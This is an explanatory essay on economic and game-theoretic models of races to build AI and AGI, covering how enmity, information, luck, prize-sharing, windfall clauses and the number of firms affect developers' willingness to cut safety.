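In the model, each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. The choice of rate doesn't limit the results, because if full safety lowered the score by two points instead of one, the results would be the same as for half the value of µ. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) allows the severity of this trade-off to vary between technologies.

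More importantly, some precautions may not slow a team down. The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explicitly assumes that developers sacrifice safety for competitive advantage, citing, among others, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But their model also assumes this trade-off, so it isn't evidence that the trade-off exists. In the 2017 discussion, another commenter argued that developers need some safety just to make systems that work in the real world, since a careless design might let in useless or hostile programs.

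Suppose teams could reach a safety level of 0.5 without losing any speed. No team would then choose a lower level, and in the case without information the risk could never exceed 50 percent, however many teams joined. But this would not stop teams from skipping the precautions above that level, which do slow them down.

### Unequal rivals

All teams in the model feel the same enmity (e) towards each other, and it never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team might hate its rivals enough to prefer a disaster to their success, but leave that possibility aside. The effect of such hatred depends on what the teams know. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, raising e from 1 to 2 would increase the risk from 50 to 75 percent. If capabilities were public, the same change would not affect the risk, because the second team already takes no precautions at e = 1.

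Differences in enmity matter more. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how much its rivals mind losing, and its own enmity has no effect. Each rival sets a limit on the leader's safety equal to its distance from the leader divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose the second team is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and the third is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The second team's limit is 0.8, but the third team's is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3. Removing the second team would not change that, while ending the third team's enmity would reduce the risk from 70 to 20 percent. In this model, agreements to share profits also work by lowering enmity.

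The model also assumes that capabilities are independent, as if no team ever learned from another. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI knowledge, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If copying brought every team halfway to the leader, the gap between the top two would halve. In the public case, the leader's safety would halve too, unless the gap was wide to begin with. An extra team that copies well is therefore more dangerous than one whose capability is set by chance.

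Mergers are harder to judge for the same reason. A participant in the 2017 discussion concluded from the paper that a single dominant developer would be best, because it would be free to be careful. The model supports this if the developer has no rivals left, but some mergers along the way could reduce safety. Suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with e = 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4. If the top two merged and kept the leader's capability, the gap would widen to 0.3 and safety would rise to 0.6. If the second and third merged instead and reached 0.75 by pooling their work, safety would fall to 0.1, even though there would be one fewer team.

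### One finish line or many

The model is not specific to AI. A commenter in *AI arms race* observed that it would apply equally well to bioengineering or a superweapon, and compared it to the race for nuclear weapons. The reply was that the model fits many problems but fits AI best. On this view, coming second in a nuclear race may not be so bad, and if neither side builds the weapons, both end up much as they were before, but with less money, whereas giving up AI would mean forgoing enormous benefits.

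Others in the discussion questioned whether there is a single race to win. Developers already compete to have the best system at each stage, because intermediate systems are valuable too. The Lawfare article goes further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line.

If the contest is a long series of smaller ones, a team that loses one can still win the next, so each loss should matter less to it. That lowers e and makes each contest safer. But ten contests with a 5 percent risk of disaster in each carry a combined risk of about 40 percent, more than many single races in the model. When the paper appeared in a journal in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues qualified the abstract, saying that their results would point to ways of making AI safer if they held in more realistic models.

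## Who takes more risk, the leader or the laggard?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team always wins, so a laggard's carelessness matters only because it puts pressure on the leader. If luck can decide a race, the laggard may win, so the risks it takes matter directly too.

### Nothing to lose

Suppose lab B is two points behind lab A, and only B has a move left. A safe move gains one point for certain. A risky move gains three points 30 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. The risky move gains only 0.9 points on average, but B can win only by taking it. A leader has the opposite preference, because extra points add nothing to a win and a setback could make it lose the race.

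*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a race with no fixed end chooses a technology with low variance, meaning a narrow spread of possible results, and the laggard chooses one with high variance. In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004), two contenders watch each other and can switch between safe and risky strategies at any time. Both take risks while they are close. Once one is far enough ahead, it plays safe and the other keeps taking risks.

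A laggard that can gamble may stay in a race it would otherwise leave. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in because a risky move might let it catch up. As the variance of that move approaches zero, epsilon-preemption returns, meaning that even the smallest lead is decisive.

A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different line of research from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two labs with fixed budgets that each choose between two lines. Labs that choose the same line succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. Suppose lab B is one step behind lab A with one round left, and the two lines succeed 50 and 40 percent of the time. If both labs choose the better line, B cannot catch up. If A chooses the better line and B chooses the other, B draws level 20 percent of the time, when its own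 line works and A's fails.

A would like to copy B, so each lab has to make its choice unpredictable. In equilibrium, A chooses the better line 60 percent of the time and B only 40 percent. B therefore makes slightly less progress on average, and the gap tends to grow. Cabral doubts that this result holds for more than two contenders. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can copy the other's course, but with more boats its best strategy is much more complicated.

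### Many contenders gambling in private

In *Gambling in Contests*, Seel and Strack (2012) allow any number of contenders. Each starts with the same stake, gambles with it in private and chooses when to stop. A contender that loses its whole stake must stop, and the contender with the highest final amount wins. Fund managers who compete for one bonus are in roughly this position.

Suppose n contenders start with 100 each and the gamble is fair. If all the others stopped at 100, a contender could gamble until it had either 101 or nothing. It would reach 101, and win, 99 percent of the time, so stopping immediately cannot be everyone's best choice.

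In equilibrium, a contender must be equally willing to stop or continue at any amount it might finish with. Because the gamble is fair, its chance of winning must then rise in a straight line with its final amount, x. Equal contenders each win 1/n of the time, so this must also be the chance of winning with exactly 100, and the chance of winning with x is x/(100n). A contender with x wins if all n − 1 rivals finish below x. The probability that any one contender finishes with x or less is therefore:

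F(x) = (x/(100n))^(1/(n−1))

Bids in the all-pay auction follow the same formula if the prize is worth 100n, but contenders here aim high by risking their stakes instead of spending effort.

| Contenders | Median final amount | Chance of losing at least 90% of the stake | Winner's average amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 133 |
| 3 | 75 | 18% | 180 |
| 5 | 31 | 38% | 278 |
| 10 | 2 | 60% | 526 |

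The average final amount is 100 in every row, but each contender takes more risk when it has more rivals, because only the best result wins.

When the starting stakes are unequal, the weaker contender gambles more. If A starts with 100 and B with 50, B gambles until it has either lost everything or reached 100, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If B reaches 100, it then behaves like A and has an even chance of winning, so overall B wins one time in four.

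Contenders will accept a gamble that loses money on average. Seel and Strack find that losses are greatest when the odds are only slightly unfavourable, because contenders stop much sooner when the odds are worse. For two equal contenders, their formula gives a maximum average loss of about 9 percent of the stake.

### When a failed gamble harms both sides

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster gives each state −1. Since e lies between 0 and 1, a disaster is always the worst outcome.

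Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. Both can see these levels, which may rise after each period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is the most dangerous choice, while deploying one level below is safer but less likely to win. A state at level 3 can win without any risk.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more. An attempt with the basic version ends the race 14 percent of the time. The leader has a 13 percent chance of winning with it and a 1 percent chance of disaster. The laggard is at the limit of its knowledge, so it has only a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. Only the leader can deploy the advanced version, which has a 14 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent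 chance of disaster. The table gives the total risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium.

| Enmity | Laggard's choice while behind | Risk if one state is behind | Risk if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Wait | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Gamble | 41% | 7% |

When enmity is 0.9, a laggard that always waits has an expected payoff of −0.88. If it gambles and its attempt ends the race, its average payoff is −0.79, because it wins three times in 14. Gambling is therefore slightly better for the laggard, although it makes the race about six times as dangerous. When enmity is 0.5, waiting has an expected payoff of −0.52 and the laggard doesn't gamble.

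Two states at level 2 can both use the basic version fairly safely. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing the race, for an average loss of e/2, where e is the level of enmity. An attempt now avoids that loss 14 percent of the time but adds a 1 percent risk of disaster. Both therefore wait if 0.14 × e/2 is no more than 0.01, which means e is about 0.14 or less.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap never makes the leader less safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can make the race more dangerous, but only if the laggard is hostile and capable. Even a very hostile laggard would wait if the basic version hardly ever worked. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

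They find a similar pattern with three states. The race is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity is low or the basic version works badly, and with a three-way tie when enmity is high and the basic version works well. In between, it can be safest with two leaders and one laggard.

### When safer technology raises the risk

If an unsafe version becomes somewhat safer, states may start using it. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of learning more. An attempt with the basic version ends the race half the time, and an attempt with the advanced version ends it 95 percent of the time. Deploying one level below the limit carries a 5 percent risk of disaster.

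If deploying at the limit carries a 22 percent risk, neither state deploys while one is behind, and both use the basic version if the laggard catches up. The total risk is about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the risk of deploying at the limit to 15 percent, both states do so immediately, and the total risk rises to about 16 percent. Further safety improvements lower the total, but even if the risk per attempt fell to 5 percent, the total would be about 5 percent, still above the original 4 percent.

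Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because hostile states are more likely to be using their most dangerous versions already. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the total risk.

They also consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or help a leader pull further ahead. Either could make the race safer in this model, but they think reducing enmity may be more effective, because higher enmity never makes the race safer. Their results describe the safest equilibrium, and real states might settle on a less safe one.

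### Knowing where a rival stands

States often don't know how far their rivals have got. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model and use it to compare races with public, private and unknown capabilities.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, where m is the decisiveness of a lead. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as in the 2013 model, gives:

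s = 2/(em)

If this is more than 1, both choose full safety. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.22 when m = 10 and 0.74 when m = 3. Without luck, they would take no precautions.

If one state is known to be ahead, the laggard is less careful. When e = 1, the ratio of the leader's safety to the laggard's equals the leader's odds of winning. With m = 5 and a capability gap of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.64 and the laggard chooses 0.29. The leader wins 69 percent of these races, but the laggard still causes nearly half of the disasters.

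As in the 2013 model, knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But whether private or public information is safer depends on luck. As luck grows more important, close rivals become much more careful when capabilities are public, while safety rises more slowly when each state knows only its own capability. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

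Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had really been ahead and had proved it. Their example of public information about a close race is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later.

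These examples are weak evidence for the model. They mostly show states working faster, which does not necessarily mean taking fewer precautions. The United States also sped up both when the Soviet Union had demonstrated its lead and when it had only claimed one.

Decisiveness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is therefore safer early in a race than near its end.

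In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed itself makes developers cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, transparency could help without any increase in speed, but only if luck still mattered enough.

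### What enmity measures

In these models, enmity (e) is the difference in payoff between winning and losing safely, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Suppose a company's existing business is worth 300, winning would add 100, and a disaster would leave it with nothing. Winning is then worth 400 and losing safely 300, so e = 100/400 = 0.25. For a start-up with no other business, losing safely and disaster are both worth nothing, so e = 1 even if it bears its rivals no ill will.

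Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish an existing rivalry between states from the harm that losing a particular race would do. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter enemies would not risk much for a slightly better fighter jet.

Fear of domination depends on what political leaders believe the technology can do. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If political leaders accepted this, they would fear losing the race less and e would fall. Karl Mueller points out that a state could still act on a mistaken belief.

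A contender may also distrust a rival's values and fear what it would do with the technology. Sharing profits would not remove that fear.

If a rival's victory seems worse than disaster, e is greater than 1, a case that Stafford and colleagues exclude. On their scale, a laggard otherwise sure to lose would then deploy even a system certain to cause a disaster. For equal rivals in a race with luck, the formula 2/(em) still applies, so with m = 5, raising e from 1 to 2 lowers the safety level from 0.4 to 0.2. Each would also prefer that its rival's system cause a disaster if the rival won, so neither would want to share safety research.

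A contender may cut safety even if it has no enmity, meaning that it doesn't mind losing in itself. Suppose A has no enmity and faces an equally capable rival, B, that chooses a safety level of only 0.2. With m = 5, A's best choice is a safety level of 0.46, because it wants to stop a more careless rival from winning. If neither contender had enmity and both understood the danger, both would choose full safety. One contender that minds losing or misjudges the risk is therefore enough to cause a dangerous race.

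### Accelerate or hold back

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the choice that the United States and China face between accelerating and cooperating to manage the risk. According to the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

In one reading of this condition, A and B are the values of finishing first and second, x is a country's chance of finishing first if it alone holds back, and c is the loss each country suffers from the danger once either accelerates. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. The first to accelerate raises its chance to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

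If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If the gain is smaller, they face a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, but each would follow a rival that did, because the danger would already exist. Both hold back if each trusts the other to do so. If finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second and x = 0.2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c rises above 30.

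Countries may have options besides changing pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round between the United States and China in which both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Pascal's Chatbot Q&As objects that RAND's model assumes both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, and that companies may not follow national policy. The condition also assumes that the countries are equally likely to win if they move at the same pace. In the example, accelerating alone quadruples a country's odds of finishing first. If the leader would otherwise win 80 percent of the time, accelerating alone would raise its chance of winning by 14 percentage points, whereas the laggard would gain 30 points by accelerating alone.

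If the danger lowered each country's payoff by 20, the laggard would accelerate first, but the leader would not. The leader would then follow, because holding back alone would cut its chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent.

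## Does sharing the prize calm the contest?

In most of these models, spending and risk-taking depend on the difference between winning and losing. Dividing one large prize among several winners narrows that difference, but it does not change total spending in the simplest all-pay auction.

### Dividing a prize and guaranteeing a share

If five equal labs compete in an all-pay auction for a single prize of 100, on average they spend 100 in total and make no profit. With two prizes of 50, the lowest bid is still sure to lose, so the labs again make no profit on average and spend the full 100. Splitting the prize doesn't reduce their average total spending as long as there are fewer prizes than labs.

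| Equal prizes | Value of each | Average total spending | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the prize does reduce the highest bid, because no lab will bid more than a single prize is worth. If the danger depends on how advanced the leading lab is, this may help even when total spending stays the same.

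With five prizes, each lab receives 20 whatever it does, so none has a reason to spend anything. If a fraction a of the total value V is split equally among the labs, whoever wins, total spending falls to (1 − a)V, because they compete only for the rest. For example, if each of the five labs is sure of 8 and the winner gets the other 60, they spend 60 in total.

Dividing the prize reduces spending more when luck matters. In Tullock's lottery, three equal labs spend a total of 66.7 on one prize of 100. If there are instead two prizes of 50, and the labs that lose the first draw enter the second with the same tickets, total spending falls to 41.7.

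When labs are unequal, the number of prizes determines which capability gap matters. Suppose A and B pay 1 for each unit of effort and C pays 2. With one prize of 100, C stays out, and A and B spend an average of 100 between them. With two prizes of 50, C would buy at most 25 units of effort, since more would cost it more than the prize is worth. A or B could therefore secure a prize by spending just over 25. Siegel's formula gives each of them an average profit of 25, and average total spending falls to 50.

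But if A pays 1, B pays 2 and C pays 2.5, dividing the prize raises total spending from 50 to 60. A is far enough ahead to discourage B from competing hard for a single prize, but B and C are close rivals for the second of two prizes. A second prize therefore calms the contest most when two labs are well ahead of all the others.

### What contest designers have found

Most research on dividing prizes is about how to get more effort out of contestants. In 1902 the scientist Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) find that when contestants each know only their own ability, a single prize produces the most total effort if each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less. If each extra unit costs more than the last (convex costs),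 several prizes may produce more.

Suppose three labs compete, and each knows only its own ability, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A unit of effort costs a lab 1 divided by its ability. Replacing one prize of 100 with two of 50 cuts average total effort from 50 to 25. A lab with an ability of 0.25 raises its effort from 1.0 to 2.6 because it has a better chance of winning a prize. A lab with an ability of 0.9 cuts its effort from 49 to 16 because it no longer has to come first to win one.

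When costs are convex, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the strongest labs' efforts differ less between the two prize structures. Weaker labs can then add more effort than the strongest labs cut. But in this example, even a small second prize raises total effort only if costs rise faster than the cube of effort. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* finds that the best design gives nearly everyone a prize when there are many contestants, costs are convex and the first unit of effort costs almost nothing.

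Results also differ when contestants are equal and know it. According to Moldovanu and Sela, Barut and Kovenock (1998) found that when each unit of effort costs the same, any division of the prize money produces the same total effort, as long as at least one contestant gets nothing. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) reports that Clark and Riis (1998) found that a single prize produces the most effort when a formula like Tullock's decides the winners.

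Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, find that more unequal prizes and additional contestants both discourage effort in an all-pay contest between equal contestants with convex costs. For example, if cost is the square of effort and three labs compete for one prize of 100, each lab's average effort is 5. Splitting the prize into two of 50 raises that average to 5.6, while increasing the number of labs to five, with a single prize of 100, lowers it to 3.3.

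The labs' combined costs average 100 in all three cases. A single prize makes each lab's effort more variable, with many low efforts and a few very high ones. Very high efforts have disproportionately high costs, so the same combined cost produces less effort. Adding contestants discourages each one but does not necessarily reduce total effort. Going from three labs to five raises total effort from 15 to 16.7, although each lab does less.

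Merging contests has a similar effect. If two labs compete for a prize of 100 and two others compete for another, each makes an average effort of 6.7. If all four compete for both prizes, the average falls to 6.4.

The table shows what happens when three labs compete for two prizes of 50 instead of one prize of 100. Effort in the last row is on a different scale because it has a different cost.

| Contest | Total effort, one prize | Total effort, two prizes | Highest effort, one prize | Highest effort, two prizes |
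|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labs, constant cost per unit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Equal labs in Tullock's lottery | 66.7 | 41.7 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Private abilities, constant cost per unit | 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Equal labs, cost rises with the square of effort | 15 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

If effort creates danger, a designer should want less of it, so the ranking of the designs reverses. Moldovanu and Sela note that a designer who considers lobbying wasteful might want to minimise it. A single prize best motivates labs with private abilities, so it becomes the worse choice for them. For equal labs with convex costs, a single prize gives the lowest total effort but the highest individual effort, so the safer design depends on whether danger comes from the whole field's work or from the most advanced lab.

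### Promising to share the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues add it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model to see whether it would also make a race safer.

Suppose every team promises to donate a share w of the prize if it wins. Let d measure how much a team minds the money going to these causes, on the same scale as enmity (e). At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A team then values its own safe success at 1 − wd instead of 1. It values a rival's safe success at (1 − w)(1 − e) + w(1 − d), because it likes the donated part equally whoever wins. The difference between the two is (1 − w)e. Dividing that difference by the value of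 winning gives the enmity that now determines how teams behave:

effective enmity = e(1 − w)/(1 − wd)

In the earlier example, A and B have publicly known capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and e = 0.5. A chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If both teams promise half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28. A can then raise its safety to 0.72 without B overtaking it, and the risk falls to 28 percent. A promise of 65 percent would lower effective enmity to 0.2, equal to the capability gap, and A would be fully safe.

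Both teams would gain from the larger promise. A's expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 0.87 and B's from 0.20 to 0.70, because guaranteed success with a large donation is better than a 60 percent risk of losing everything. In this example, A would agree to a clause that ensured full safety as long as d was no more than about 0.71. A leader that is already fully safe would lose by signing, but the clause is unnecessary in that case.

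If teams sign before they know their capabilities, the clause must cover the whole prize to guarantee safety, because the top two teams might turn out to be almost equal. Each team would then have a certain payoff of 1 − d. Suppose e = 0.5 and µ = 2, and capabilities become public after signing. Without a clause, each of two teams expects a payoff of 0.58, so both would sign if d were no more than 0.42. Each of five teams expects only 0.33, so all five would sign even if d were as high as 0.67, when they would like the causes receiving the donations less than a rival's victory.

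In the model, therefore, a windfall clause becomes more attractive as the number of contenders grows. But Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so none can benefit without giving something up. This condition also lets any competitor block the agreement, and a larger field has more potential holdouts. O'Keefe and co-authors argued that signing would cost little in advance because profits large enough to trigger the clause were unlikely. That argument weakens as developers come to expect such profits.

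### Stepping aside for a careful rival

A developer could also promise to stop competing when a rival gets close. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 charter because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

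B could encourage A to be safer by promising to step aside if A's safety is at least 0.9. If A believes B, it can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.9 without fear of losing. But B would then be tempted to break the promise, because letting A win is worth 0.45 to B, while B could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth almost 0.7. Unless something binds B to the promise, A cannot rely on it.

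One developer's promise also has limited value when there are other close rivals. If team C has a capability of 0.5 and makes no promise, A cannot raise its safety above 0.6. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would have to decide which rival qualified and whether the trigger had been met.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise still stands. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not repeat the promise or mention the charter. Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but omitting the promise does not formally withdraw it.

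More recent statements make OpenAI seem less likely to step aside. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that in October Altman told staff OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. He described a merger of the main AI labs as one option but preferred international regulation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. On that view, helping the leading lab could dangerously concentrate power even if it made the technology safer.

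### Whether the promises would bind

Bova and colleagues argue that a windfall clause is credible because teams would rarely want to leave it once they knew their positions. In the example with A and B, suppose the teams had promised the whole prize before the race. A would expect 0.80 under that clause, 0.87 under a 65 percent clause and 0.40 with no clause. A would therefore ask to weaken the clause but not to abolish it.

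This comparison covers only the period before anyone has won. Once A had succeeded safely, it could raise its payoff to 1 by keeping the whole prize. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the teams thought a 65 percent promise had only an even chance of being enforced, it would affect their choices as much as a promise of about 33 percent, and the risk of disaster would be about 45 percent instead of zero.

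OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. It once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause. In 2025 it announced a move to ordinary shares, saying that the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI developer seemed likely, but not when there were many developers. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

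An outside authority may be able to hold a company to some of its promises. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to prioritise safety and keep charitable assets for their intended purpose. A rival developer has no comparable authority over OpenAI.

The law can also be an obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under American antitrust law, alleging an agreement to slow AI. A promise to stop competing with a particular rival could face a similar challenge. Donating profits to charity does not require a developer to compete less, so it may be easier to defend.

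### Power and new entrants

In the windfall model, the prize can be divided like money. But a winner might also gain military or political power that it could not or would not share. Suppose such power makes up half of the prize's value to A and B, and the teams feel the same enmity about both halves. Even if they promised to give away all the money, they would be sharing only half the prize, and the risk of disaster would still be 28 percent. If they minded a rival's power more than its wealth, the risk would be higher.

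According to Euronews, Altman proposes sharing the technology itself widely so that nobody holds all the power. This could make losing less frightening, but only if the losers expected the winner to keep providing access.

Sharing the prize could also attract more contenders. Suppose labs must pay 10 to enter Tullock's lottery. Three can enter without expecting a loss if there is one prize of 100, but four can if there are two prizes of 50. Spending on the contest itself still falls, from 66.7 to 58.3, but total spending including entry costs rises slightly, from 96.7 to 98.3.

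Splitting a fixed sum into several prizes does not always attract more entrants. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) points out that more prizes give each contestant a better chance of winning but make each prize smaller. In the search contest in *Crowdsearch* (2023), a single prize attracts the most participants and equal prizes attract the fewest, partly because a second prize is available only if at least two people find what they are looking for. Adding a prize without reducing the first, as Naudé and Dimitri propose, does raise spending.

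New entrants could cancel the safety benefit of sharing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, µ = 1 and two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. If three more teams joined because losing had become less bad, the risk would return to 67 percent. Such entry is more likely if only contenders receive a share, because a company would then have to join the race to get one. If the money went to the general public, starting another lab would not entitle anyone to a larger share.

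## What changes when every firm would suffer the same catastrophe?

Armstrong and colleagues already assume that a disaster would ruin every team. But their model leaves out budgets and time, so it can't show what happens when a new firm brings its own money into the race, or how long firms would wait for safety research to catch up. Several newer models include resources or time.

### One pool of resources, more firms

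*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build AGI and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk.

A simpler race than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI first and safely, gains nothing if a rival does, and loses 100 if anyone's AGI causes a catastrophe. On Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's scale, that is an enmity of 0.5. The probability that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources the firm puts into speed. If every firm put all its resources into speed, the industry's hazard rate for reaching AGI would be 60 percent a year. Each firm chooses one split of its resources and keeps it. The interest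 rate is 5 percent a year.

| Firms sharing the pool | Share put into speed, and risk of catastrophe | Average time to AGI | Average gain per firm when AGI arrives | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 12.2 years | 73 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 7.6 years | 17 | 20.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 6.1 years | −13 | 28.4% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 5.7 years | −22 | 30.8% |

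A firm with no rivals gives up safety only because it is impatient. Competition adds a second reason, which is to take some of the rivals' chance of winning. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because any increase in one firm's chance reduces the chances of the others. A firm with more rivals can gain more this way, because their combined chance of winning is larger.

### Racing for something that nobody wants

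Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but firms in markets above that size race anyway.

In the example, the critical size is three. With five firms, each loses 13 on average when AGI arrives, so all five would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that quit would still face a 27.5 percent chance of losing 100 in a catastrophe caused by another firm, and would give up its own one-in-five chance of building AGI first. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the university where two of the authors work, Wioletta Dziuda likewise says that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

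Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A firm could, out of self-interest, want a rule that binds everyone, because it would relieve the pressure to cut safety. But leaders might also call for regulation to burden smaller rivals, and the model can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

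*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which developers undervalue the option to wait because they fear being second. Its evidence is that major laboratories have shut down safety teams, which is weak support because a company might close a team for many reasons.

### When more resources make the race safer

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe below the critical market size and raises it above. In the last column of the table, where firms have ten times the resources, the risk falls for one or two firms, stays the same for three and rises for five or ten.

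This happens in the example because extra resources shorten the wait for AGI whatever the split between speed and safety, so changing the split alters the date by less. Two firms are impatient for AGI, which is a reason to favour speed, while ten would rather postpone it, which is a reason to favour safety. Extra resources therefore weaken the two firms' reason to favour speed and the ten firms' reason to favour safety.

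A limit on computing power could therefore backfire when few firms compete. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the example, going from two firms to one cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, while giving two firms ten times the resources cuts it by less than 2.

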